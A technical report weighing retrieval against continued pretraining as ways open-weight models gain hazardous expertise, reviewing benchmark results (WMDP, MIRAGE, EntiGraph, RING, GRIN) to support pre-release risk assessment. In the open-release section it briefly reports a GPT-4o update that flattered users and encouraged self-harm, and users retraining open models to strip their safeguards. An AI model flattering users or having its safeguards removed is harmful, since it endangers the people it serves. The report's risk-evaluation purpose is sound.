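# Retrieval over specialist literature compared with continued pretraining as a source of hazardous expertise in open-weight models

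## Two ways to give an open model specialist knowledge

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. This report concerns large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text to produce text of their own. They have broad general knowledge but patchier knowledge of narrow fields. There are two main ways to equip one to answer specialist questions, for instance about pharmacology or network security. In continued pretraining, the model is trained further on a large body of text from the field, so that the knowledge ends up in its parameters. In retrieval, the parameters stay the same, and software finds relevant passages in an outside collection and adds them to the model's input each time someone asks a question.

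Most uses of either method are ordinary. The comparison matters for safety because some specialist knowledge could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. If retrieval already gives an attacker everything that continued pretraining would, the training adds little danger. If it doesn't, a model that looked acceptable at release could become much more useful to an attacker who is willing to train it.

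### What each method does to a model

A harmless example is the question of whether a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, may also take the antibiotic clarithromycin. The answer is no, because clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that breaks simvastatin down. Simvastatin then builds up in the blood and can damage muscle.

How likely a general model is to know this depends on its original pretraining. During pretraining, the model is given a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually came next more likely. The program repeats this over a vast body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then train the model on instructions and preferred answers, so that it answers a question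 instead of continuing it. If the pretraining text discussed the two drugs often enough, the model will probably answer correctly. But the model doesn't contain a table of drug interactions, and it may not have learned a fact that appeared only a few times.

Continued pretraining takes the finished model and trains it further on next-word prediction, this time using pharmacology text. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the aim as updating the model on new unlabelled text while preserving its broad competence. Articles and textbooks count as unlabelled text because nobody has to turn them into questions and answers. The result is called the adapted model, and the general model it came from is its base model. If the training has worked, the adapted model can answer the simvastatin question from the question alone. How reliably the training stores individual facts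 has to be tested by experiment. The model may also have picked up habits of the field. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which adapts a model to statistics, credits continued pretraining with teaching vocabulary and even implicit patterns of reasoning, but adds that the model is still being trained only to predict text, so trainers usually follow it with another round of instruction training.

Retrieval adds text to the prompt, which the model reads before it answers. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the process into stages in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. In the first, before anyone asks a question, software splits the collection of drug labels, reviews and textbook chapters into passages short enough to search. A crude splitter cuts at a fixed length regardless of meaning, which can leave the names of two drugs in one passage and the warning about them in the next.

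When the question arrives, the system searches the passages. Keyword search looks for the query's words. It works well for rare, exact terms such as "clarithromycin", but it would miss a passage warning that macrolide antibiotics raise the blood level of some statins, because that passage names neither drug in the question. Embedding search can find such a passage. A separate model converts each passage and the query into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Many systems run both searches and merge the results, because each can find passages the other misses.

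A ranking step then orders the candidates using a slower, more exact comparison, and the system pastes the best few into the prompt. It leaves out the rest because models use long prompts less well than short ones and tend to miss information in the middle. With the right passage a few lines above the question, the simvastatin problem becomes closer to reading comprehension than recall.

A pipeline like this searches only once, so, as Tang and colleagues point out, it cannot recover from a bad first query. Agentic search removes that limit by letting the model run the search itself. *ITER* (2026), a paper on search tools for such systems, traces the approach to programs that made searching one of the steps in solving a problem, so that the model can look something up, read it and search again. Suppose the first query, on the safety of simvastatin, returns only a general list of side effects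 and a remark that the enzyme CYP3A4 clears the drug. The model can then search for antibiotics that block CYP3A4 and find clarithromycin on the list. A search is agentic if the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so a pipeline programmed to run a fixed number of rounds doesn't qualify. For easy questions, a fixed pipeline may be cheaper and more reliable.

Agentic search requires more subject knowledge from the model than a fixed pipeline does, because the model must recognize when the first results don't address the question and then write a useful second query. Continued pretraining might therefore help even when every fact is available to look up.

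### The comparison that counts

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, an early side-by-side test of the two methods, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compare the choice to students taking an exam. One student has the textbook only during the exam, another studied it beforehand, and a third lost access to it when the exam was announced. The analogy leaves out the student who matters most for risk assessment, one who studied the textbook and also has it during the exam.

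A two-by-two comparison tests the base model and the adapted model both closed-book, with no text supplied, and open-book, with text supplied. This yields four accuracy scores, where accuracy (A) is the share of questions a model gets right: A(base), A(base, retrieval), A(adapted) and A(adapted, retrieval).

Announcements of adapted models mostly report A(adapted) − A(base), the improvement in closed-book accuracy. That is a fair measure of what the training put into the parameters. It is a poor measure of what the training is worth to an attacker, because nobody who can download and retrain a model has to work closed-book. The attacker's alternative is the base model with a search tool, so the gain from training is

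A(adapted, retrieval) − A(base, retrieval).

This difference is the added value of continued pretraining. The closed-book improvement does not determine it, as some invented numbers show (all but the last column in per cent correct, the last in percentage points):

| Relation between the methods | Base | Adapted | Base with retrieval | Adapted with retrieval | Added value of continued pretraining |
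|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Additive | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Complements | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 20 |

An announcement would report the same ten-point improvement in every row. If the methods are substitutes, training has stored facts that the search would have found anyway. If they are additive, each corrects different mistakes, so the gains add up. They would be complements if training made the model better at using what it finds, for example by giving it the vocabulary to write sharper queries or the background to tell a current guideline from an outdated one. They could also be partial substitutes, with an added value between zero and ten points.

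Continued pretraining can also make a model with retrieval less accurate. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) notes that naive continued pretraining is known to damage an instruction-tuned model's ability to follow instructions, which may lead it to make worse use of the passages in its prompt. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests on anatomy questions, training raised the closed-book score of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, from 55.6% to 57.0%. With retrieval, however, the untrained version scored 68.1% and the trained one 65.9%. That difference is only three answers on a 135-question test, so it is weak evidence, but the closed-book scores alone would have wrongly suggested that training helped with retrieval too. On astronomy questions, training raised the score of Llama 2 7B, another small model, by 8.6 points closed-book and by 5.3 points when both versions had retrieval, so the two methods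 are partial substitutes.

There is no good reason to expect retrieval to add the same amount to every model. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of general web text, then gave them search collections of varying sizes. The benefit of retrieval depended on the model's size and earlier training, but the direction of the effect depended on the measure. Smaller and less trained models gained more in the probability they gave to the correct answer, whereas larger and more trained models mostly gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, as would be expected if retrieval and pretraining were complements. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and general pretraining differs from training on one field, so the study is weak evidence of how much retrieval would add to a large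 adapted model, though it does rule out assuming that the gains from retrieval and training simply add up.

A weak retrieval system leaves many errors for training to fix, so a study that uses one will tend to make continued pretraining look more valuable than it would be to someone with a good agentic search tool. Singh and colleagues used one retriever, always pasted in five passages, and acknowledge that better systems would probably gain more. A fair two-by-two comparison must also use the same text for training and retrieval, because otherwise it partly measures which text was better.

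### What the questions can measure

Researchers test models for dangerous expertise with proxy questions, which cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but tends to go with that expertise. A public test that asked directly for weapon-making details would spread them, and running it might be illegal in some countries. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known set, which first had 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists wrote questions about research that comes before hazardous knowledge, topics close to it, and parts of it that are less sensitive than the whole. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed material that fell under export controls.

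Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. They do not consider a model with a high score necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. Developers have adopted similar reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a difference on the chemistry questions does not establish a difference in operational capability, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats some tests as able to rule out a dangerous level of capability but not to confirm one.

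In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models scored low on proxy questions but could still use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. A low closed-book score therefore shows that the knowledge is absent from the parameters, but it is very weak evidence of what the model can do when it can retrieve specialist literature.

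High scores can also make it hard to measure what retrieval or training adds. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares several open models, and two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, score about 86% on the biology questions, apparently without any search. Retrieval and training together could add at most 14 points, so a comparison on such questions might find almost no added value simply because the scores were already high.

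Even answering every multiple-choice question correctly would fall well short of being able to do the work. Picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it unprompted, and real projects involve many steps, any of which can fail. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people seldom write down and mostly learn by doing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, gives as examples keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants with and without access to language models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because demonstration conveys such skills better than text.

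Tacit knowledge limits both continued pretraining and retrieval, because both draw on the same written record and neither can supply a skill that nobody wrote down. Some practical know-how is written down, scattered through troubleshooting notes and discussions, and models can use it. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Training on many such fragments might teach a model something that no single retrieved passage contains. That would be an advantage of continued pretraining, and a test made of factual questions could easily miss it.

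Studies of uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with a model than with the resources otherwise available, come closer to the real concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists such studies among its priorities for biological and chemical security. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to attempt weapons work, so they set harmless tasks that require similar skills. The usual comparison group has the internet and no model, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices worked on computer-based biology problems. That design measures what a model adds to a search engine. To measure what continued pretraining adds, a study would have to give both groups a search tool, then give one group the original open model and the other the adapted version.

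### Why open release changes the question, and for whom

A developer that serves a model over the internet can withdraw it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. Nobody can recall those copies, monitor their use or stop their owners from retraining them.

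Anyone assessing an open model before release has to judge it together with whatever users could add later. Retrieval is easier to anticipate than continued pretraining, because the assessor can attach a good search tool and run the tests again. To anticipate continued pretraining, the assessor has to do the training or reason from cases where someone else did. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how much continued pretraining adds beyond retrieval. If it adds almost nothing, the base model with strong retrieval is a fair stand-in for what a user could make by training it on the literature. If it adds a lot, tests of the released model will understate the risk, no matter how good the search tool is.

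Assessors also have to choose a baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and technologies, and warns that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. OpenAI's framework measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Against that baseline, an open model with retrieval may already count as substantial help, even if continued pretraining adds nothing.

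How much this matters depends on the user, because three kinds of actor lack different things. A novice lacks the vocabulary to ask good questions, the judgement to spot a wrong answer, and hands-on skill. Agentic search partly makes up for the missing vocabulary because the model writes the queries. A better informed model might help with judgement, and text helps least with hands-on skill. The term "novice" also covers a wide range of people. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes much of the public.

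A trained specialist can search the literature unaided and recognise a bad answer, but is short of time and lacks expertise in neighbouring fields that a project may require. Retrieval speeds up the reading. Continued pretraining would make much difference only if it improved more than the model's recall, for example by helping it reason more soundly about a specialty the person doesn't know.

A well-funded group can hire specialists and pay for computing, so it is the most likely of the three to do its own continued pretraining. But it tends to lack materials, equipment, hands-on experience and the ability to work unnoticed, and a model that answers more questions correctly helps with few of these. Experts have not settled whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mainly enables novices to cause harm, and the case for worrying about continued pretraining depends partly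 on the answer. Novices seem to need the added knowledge most. They are the least able to train a model, but they don't have to if someone else publishes an adapted one. People already share modified open models for harmful purposes, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that users have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards.

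## Controlled experiments on training facts in and looking them up

The cleanest comparisons of continued pretraining and retrieval use ordinary text such as news reports, film articles and short stories, because researchers can control which facts were in a model's earlier training data. If that data ended in 2022, it cannot cover an event from 2023, so a correct answer about the event must come from the new training, a retrieved passage or a good guess. The separation is rarely this clean in medicine and computer security, because general pretraining already covers much of both fields.

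### Why training on a text rarely teaches its rarer facts

Ovadia and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. Pretraining had already covered the anatomy and astronomy in their other tests, so they added 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, which were too recent to be in the pretraining data of any of their three models. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia passages, which the researchers used both as a search collection and as training text. They made a second training set by adding ten paraphrases of each passage. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would give about 25.

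| Model | Base | Trained on original text | Trained on paraphrases | Base with retrieval | Original-text training with retrieval | Paraphrase training with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 32.6 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.0 | 82.6 |

Retrieval raised Mistral's score by 39.4 points, and training on paraphrases raised it by 10.7. Training on the original wording alone raised Mistral's score by only 2.3 points and lowered Llama 2's by more than 13. With retrieval switched on, continued pretraining lowered the score in all six comparisons, by between 4.5 points for Mistral trained on paraphrases and 25.9 points for Llama 2 trained on the original text.

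Ovadia and colleagues suggest that the training damaged other abilities (catastrophic forgetting) and that a later round of instruction training might have helped. Their test also favoured retrieval, because GPT-4 had written every question from a passage in the search collection, so the collection always contained the answer. The result is good evidence that simple training on a small text can do more harm than good once a model has a search tool, but much weaker evidence about careful training.

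All three models' accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases, and Ovadia and colleagues hypothesise that models learn a new fact only if training repeats it in many different forms. Repeating the same sentence works less well, because next-word training only requires the model to reproduce that sentence. A model that has learned to continue "A is" with "B" may still fail when asked about B, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

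Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* that a model can learn to recite a text and still answer most questions about it incorrectly. They trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia articles about films of 2023 until its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about each next word, fell to 1, which means that it predicted every word with certainty. The model could in effect recite the articles, but it answered only 27.6% of questions about them correctly. Llama 2 70B reached 41.7% after similar training. Without this training, but with the relevant article in the prompt, the two models scored 72.2% and 78.2%.

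The article on *Oppenheimer* illustrates the problem. It names the film's editor in the middle of a paragraph, in a sentence that does not repeat the film's title. To answer a question about who edited *Oppenheimer*, the model must have stored the name together with the title, and predicting the next word of that sentence doesn't force it to do so. Jiang and colleagues got better results by training on questions and answers first, so that the model had practised the form in which people ask for facts before it read the articles. That raised the scores to 45.4% and 62.7%. Even then, the trained 70-billion-parameter model did worse from memory than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did with the article in its prompt. (Real retrieval would do somewhat less well, since Jiang and colleagues supplied the right article without having to search for it.)

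This problem mostly doesn't affect well-known facts, because the web repeats them in thousands of different sentences. A detail that appears in a single paper lacks that repetition, so continued pretraining on raw text is least effective for the facts that general pretraining missed, which are the ones somebody would be training the model to add.

### Rewriting a small collection many times

If training needs variety, a language model can supply it by rewriting the source. Yang, Band and colleagues tried this in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024), using 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and ideas in a document, then write about how two or three of them are related in it. For a detective story, one text might discuss the detective and the suspect, and another the suspect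 and a missing letter. GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times the length of the original collection.

Continued pretraining on text generated by EntiGraph raised Llama 3 8B's closed-book score from 39.49% to 56.22% on 4,609 four-option questions about the original documents. Training on the original documents alone left the model below its starting score. Training on simple rephrasings worked better than training on the originals, but the benefit grew much more slowly than EntiGraph's, presumably because a rephrased document keeps the same facts in the same combinations.

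Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling bought about the same number of points. Yang and colleagues explain the curve with a simple model in which knowledge is a network of relations between things. A document may connect A to B and B to C without ever connecting A to C. Training on it stores the two stated links, and a synthetic text about A and C adds the third. After t synthetic texts, the share of possible links that the model has stored is approximately

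Acc(t) = p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t).

Here p is the share of links that the source states, and C is roughly the share that a reader could work out by chaining the stated ones. The sum runs over groups of links, where group k makes up a fraction μ(k) of the total and each new text has a probability a_k of supplying any given link in the group. Links that many texts supply appear early and obscure ones appear late, so growth slows and then levels off. In this model, rewriting the source can add only links that follow from what the source states.

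Yang and colleagues also tested the trained model with retrieval, which gives all four scores of a two-by-two comparison (in per cent):

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.49 | 60.35 |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.22 | 62.60 |

Yang and colleagues claim that training provides over 80% of retrieval's improvement. This correctly compares the 16.73 points gained from training alone with the 20.86 gained from retrieval alone, and it is an impressive result for knowledge stored in the parameters. But someone who already has a search tool would gain only 62.60 − 60.35 = 2.25 points from the training, or about 104 more correct answers out of 4,609, because the tool already supplies most of the same information. Yang and colleagues call the two methods complementary, meaning that the combination beats retrieval alone, but in the terms of the earlier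 table they are partial substitutes that are close to full ones.

Even the 2.25 points may overstate what the training adds, because the two methods used different text. The trained model was trained on hundreds of millions of tokens of GPT-4's analysis, while the search tool held only the original documents.

Retrieval placed at least one passage from the right document in the prompt for 99.63% of questions, but the base model still got about 40% of the questions wrong. Some of those passages may have come from the wrong part of the document, but GPT-4 scored 86.09% when given the whole document. A stronger model with better access to the text could therefore gain most of the missing points, while the synthetic training recovered few of them.

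Rewriting seems to help even when it adds no knowledge from a stronger model. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, used 117 recent news articles and 468 questions. Plain continued pretraining of Llama 2 7B gave modest gains, but adding many rewrites in varied styles brought the model close to the score it got when a search tool supplied the best-matching article. Paraphrases written by Llama 2 itself worked about as well as those by GPT-4o. However, the largest gains came from rewrites in question-and-answer form, some of which may have resembled the test questions. Without the question-and-answer rewrites, training only approached the score from a weaker form of retrieval that supplied fragments of articles.

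Abonizio and colleagues also found that retrieval lowered accuracy on seven unrelated sets of questions, and by more than most of the training methods did. Their system pasted news into every prompt, including prompts about everyday physics, and the irrelevant text apparently interfered with the model's answers. An agentic system could avoid much of this by searching only when necessary.

### How size and earlier training change what retrieval adds

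All but one of these tests used small models, and results from small models could mislead if retrieval matters more or less as models grow. Singh and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence. They trained models of six sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens and tested them on nine sets of questions. Their experiment shows how the benefit of looking text up changes as a model is trained on more of it, but does not measure the added value of continued pretraining.

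They summarise the results in a formula:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10^9)^(−δ) × ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10^9)

L is the loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answer, so lower is better. The other terms are as follows:

- N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the search collection.
- P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval. It equals A(N/10^9)^(−α) + B(D/10^9)^(−β) + L₀, which falls as the model or its training data grows but never goes below the floor L₀.
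- C sets the scale of retrieval's benefit. For a model with a billion parameters and ten training tokens per parameter, the two brackets that follow C both equal 1.
- δ describes how the benefit changes with size. If δ is positive, larger models gain less.
- ζ does the same for training. If ζ is positive, models that have read more text per parameter gain less.
- The logarithm makes each further addition to the search collection worth less than the one before, and η sets how quickly the benefit begins.

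Singh and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each set of questions. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, δ was about 0.6. At the same amount of training per parameter, a model ten times larger would therefore get only a quarter as much reduction in loss from the same search collection. A simpler formula in which retrieval helped every model equally predicted the results less well on all nine sets, but the difference was modest. Its average error was 7.04%, against 6.29% for the full formula.

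Most of the benefit came from fairly small collections. A collection with one token per model parameter, which is a billion tokens for a billion-parameter model, gave a median of 91% of the largest observed gain. Enlarging it to as much as twenty tokens per parameter added little. These results don't establish how much specialist literature a search tool needs, since one relevant paper could matter more to a specialist question than a billion random tokens. The collections were random samples of the web and the questions were general, so a bigger sample mostly added similar material.

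Singh and colleagues also tested whether retrieval might help by supplying information absent from the model's training data or by bringing back information the model was trained on but cannot reliably recall. They compared retrieval from new text with retrieval from the model's own training data. For models of 728 million parameters and above, retrieval from the training data kept 72–92% of the gain. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that training on film articles was a poor replacement for having them in the prompt. An adapted model could therefore still benefit from searching the literature it was trained on.

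The constants also show the opposite trend for accuracy described earlier. When Singh and colleagues refitted the formula to the error rate on the six multiple-choice sets, both δ and ζ were negative on all six. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, ten times as much training per parameter would reduce the improvement in loss by about 30% but multiply the improvement in accuracy by more than six. The trend reverses once the calculation includes the wrong options. A passage on the right topic may make every option more probable for a weak model, while a stronger model can use the passage to tell the options apart.

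It is unknown which of these trends would continue in a model hundreds of times larger. Singh and colleagues tested their formula by leaving out one model size at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The average error was 5.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model, which is about three times the size of the next largest, and 33.4% for the 30-million-parameter model, which is between four and five times smaller than the next smallest. A trillion-parameter model would be more than 300 times the size of the largest one tested. The formula for loss predicts that such a model would get less than 2% of the benefit on Natural Questions that a billion-parameter model gets, while the fits to accuracy predict the opposite trend.

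Besides being small, the models in the study had at most about 150 training tokens per parameter, whereas Llama 3 8B, already an old model, had nearly 1,900. The study therefore gives no usable estimate of how many points retrieval, or continued pretraining on top of it, would add to a large open-weight model today.

### Tests on facts newer than the model

More recent work suggests that ordinary continued pretraining remains a slow way to teach new facts. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) covers six models trained further on newer web text. Their average score on questions about events after their original training data ended rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, and five of the six improved. Models that were originally trained on less text for their size tended to learn more. Six models are too few to establish that trend, but if it holds, the heavily trained open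 models now in use would be among the harder ones to teach.

Researchers have responded with more elaborate training, sometimes aiming to outperform retrieval. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), for example, is subtitled "Scaling Parametric Knowledge Acquisition Beyond RAG" (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual technical name for retrieval). Three other studies from 2026 give scores for trained and retrieving models side by side.

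Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used more than 10,000 questions about events of 2024, each of which required combining two or more facts (a "multi-hop" question). Continued pretraining raised Mistral 7B's score from 27.6% to 32.0%, and retrieval raised it to 65.4%. Training on questions with their answers did best, at 81.3%. The three methods ranked in the same order on two versions of Llama 2.

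That top score is hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the practice questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same short passages, so the model may have practised on many of the facts in the test. The model also learned only to choose among four options, and could have picked up on patterns in how language models write wrong answers. The continued pretraining adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much the model could store. The comparison is therefore informative about retrieval but fairly weak evidence about either kind of training.

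In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) tried to build something closer to a replacement for search. They translated about 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025 into English and trained a separate block of memory inside the model on them. They then taught the model to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering. To improve its recall, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and is rewarded for good ones. The test questions came from articles used in the memory training but in neither of the later stages.

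With the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, RING scored 35.08% in English, compared with 26.92% for ordinary training of all the parameters and 39.51% for the best retrieval system. With the 14-billion-parameter version, RING scored 41.19% in English and beat the same retrieval system, which scored 38.26%. In Chinese, RING stayed slightly behind, at 37.92% against 39.82%. The English result is less convincing because retrieval became less accurate when Xu and colleagues switched to the larger model. A more capable model should make better use of the same passages, so the retrieval system may not have suited the larger model.

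*From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) also used reinforcement learning, in a method called GRIN. When a model lacks a fact, all its attempts at a question about that fact are wrong, so it gets no reward to learn from. GRIN therefore adds a correct answer to the attempts. Hou and colleagues applied it to the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and built two tests. BLANK covers documents whose facts were almost entirely missing from the model, and COUNTER uses rewritten articles whose invented facts contradict what the model had already learned.

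Scores in the table are percentages. "Simpler training" means continued pretraining in Yang, Song and colleagues, ordinary training of all parameters in Xu and colleagues, and the strongest earlier training method in Hou and colleagues.

| Test | Base | Simpler training | Best training method | Base with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop events, Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 81.3 | 65.4 |
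| RING, English, 8B | 6.75 | 26.92 | 35.08 | 39.51 |
| RING, English, 14B | 7.26 | 28.78 | 41.19 | 38.26 |
| GRIN, BLANK | 4.33 | 24.30 | 35.11 | 40.03 |
| GRIN, COUNTER | 2.33 | 24.59 | 43.65 | 38.60 |

Newer training methods have narrowed the gap between a model working from memory and one with a search tool, and in some tests they have closed it. Part of the improvement comes from teaching models to use what they have stored. The final training stage, reinforcement learning, added more than six points to the 8-billion-parameter RING model's score. Without it, the model scored 28.41%, little better than with ordinary training. Earlier comparisons that stopped after next-word training probably underestimated how much a determined developer could get into a model's parameters.

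### Which questions favour training

Hou and colleagues report their results by type of question, and there are large differences between types that the averages don't show. Single-fact questions ask for a fact stated in one sentence of the source. Multi-source questions ask for two to four separate facts at once, which may be in different paragraphs or documents. Inference questions require a further step, such as working out someone's age from two dates. "Page supplied" means the model had the source page in its prompt and didn't have to search for it.

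| Test and question type | Trained with GRIN | Base with retrieval | Base with page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLANK, single fact | 52.49 | 69.50 | 76.54 |
| BLANK, multi-source | 21.16 | 11.26 | 34.81 |
| BLANK, inference | 31.69 | 39.34 | 36.61 |
| COUNTER, single fact | 54.64 | 70.79 | 84.08 |
| COUNTER, multi-source | 34.37 | 7.34 | 43.12 |
| COUNTER, inference | 42.38 | 37.67 | 45.43 |

Retrieval does much better than training when the task is to look up one fact. Training does better when the model has to combine several scattered facts, and results on inference are mixed. This makes sense because the retrieval system searched once and took the top three passages, which is often enough to find one fact but often too little to find four. A trained model has no such limit on how many facts it can use, although it recalls each one less reliably.

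Retrieval more than doubled accuracy on the multi-hop questions tested by Yang, Song and colleagues. This apparent contradiction is probably explained by where the facts were. The question writers worked from one passage of about 200 tokens at a time, so a single successful search could retrieve all the facts needed to answer a question. Whether retrieval works seems to depend less on the number of facts in a question than on the number of places a system has to look for them.

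The advantage that Hou and colleagues found for training would probably shrink considerably against a better search system. Their test did not include agentic search, which could look up the facts one after another. The small model was also poor at using the text it was given, answering only 34.81% of the multi-source questions in BLANK even with the right page supplied. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a stronger model, answered 92.83% with the documents in its prompt.

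Retrieval was also better at replacing facts a model had already learned. Hou and colleagues sampled five answers to each single-fact question in COUNTER. The old fact appeared in at least one answer for 24.05% of questions after GRIN training and for 8.93% with retrieval. Training had added the new facts without fully displacing the old ones, so a user who asked several times could get contradictory answers.

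None of the three studies gave a trained model a search tool, so none measured what continued pretraining adds to search. The two experiments here that did test the combination, by Ovadia and colleagues and with EntiGraph, found changes of between −25.9 and +2.25 points, using cruder training than the methods of 2026. If the newer methods add more, the scores by question type suggest that the gain would appear mainly on questions whose facts are spread across several documents. Agentic search also has the most room to improve on a single search for those questions, so a test of the combination would need to include agentic search.

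## Medical question answering with both methods tested together

Medicine allows a much larger test than news articles or short stories, because developers have trained models on tens of billions of tokens of biomedical text and a search tool can cover much of the same literature. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), Xiong, Jin and colleagues assembled a set of medical questions called MIRAGE and a retrieval toolkit called MedRAG, then tested six language models with and without retrieval. The six included Llama 2 70B, a general open-weight model from 2023, and MEDITRON-70B, which Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues made from Llama 2 by continued pretraining (*MEDITRON-70B*, 2023). The tests of these two models cover neither method, each method alone, and both together.

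Both models are obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence of what an open model can answer today. The test is still useful because few others include an adapted model with a search tool, and because its weaknesses show what a better test would have to control for.

### How MIRAGE works

MIRAGE has 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five existing datasets. Three contain four-option exam questions: MMLU-Med (1,089 questions on six biomedical subjects), MedQA-US (1,273 from the United States medical licensing exam) and MedMCQA (4,183 from Indian medical entrance exams). The other two cover research findings. PubMedQA* has 500 yes, no or maybe questions based on abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. BioASQ-Y/N has 618 yes-or-no questions from an annual competition. Both literature datasets originally supplied a passage containing the answer. Xiong and colleagues removed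 it (hence the asterisk in PubMedQA*), so a model had to answer from its training or search for the finding.

The search collection combined 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, 18 medical textbooks, about 9,300 articles from the clinical reference StatPearls, and Wikipedia, in passages averaging 221 tokens. One keyword search program and three embedding programs each ranked the passages, and the system merged the four rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. A passage in position r of a ranking gets 1/(k + r) points, where k is a constant, and the passages are then ordered by their total points. Passages that several programs rank highly therefore end up near the top. The system put the top 32 passages in the prompt and told the model to reason step by step before answering. It searched with only the question, because a real user would have no answer options.

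Retrieval raised or lowered scores depending on the collection searched. GPT-3.5, one of the other models tested, averaged 60.7% without retrieval, 69.7% with only PubMed, and 57.7% with only the textbooks. The textbooks helped slightly on exam questions but lowered the score on BioASQ-Y/N from 74.3% to 60.7%.

### What training added with and without retrieval

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with Llama 2 70B as the base model and MEDITRON-70B as the adapted one. The last two columns give the gain from adaptation in percentage points. The average counts each dataset equally.

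| Questions | Base | Adapted | Base with retrieval | Adapted with retrieval | Gain, closed-book | Gain, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 57.39 | 64.92 | 54.55 | 65.38 | 7.53 | 10.83 |
| MedQA-US | 47.84 | 51.69 | 44.93 | 49.57 | 3.85 | 4.64 |
| MedMCQA | 42.60 | 46.74 | 43.08 | 52.67 | 4.14 | 9.59 |
| PubMedQA* | 42.20 | 53.40 | 50.40 | 56.40 | 11.20 | 6.00 |
| BioASQ-Y/N | 61.17 | 68.45 | 73.95 | 76.86 | 7.28 | 2.91 |
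| Average | 50.24 | 57.04 | 53.38 | 60.18 | 6.80 | 6.80 |

On average, adaptation adds 57.04 − 50.24 = 6.80 points closed-book and 60.18 − 53.38 = 6.80 points with retrieval. Retrieval adds 3.14 points to either model. Taken at face value, the gains from the two methods are exactly additive, and the gain from continued pretraining is three times the 2.25 points in the EntiGraph experiment.

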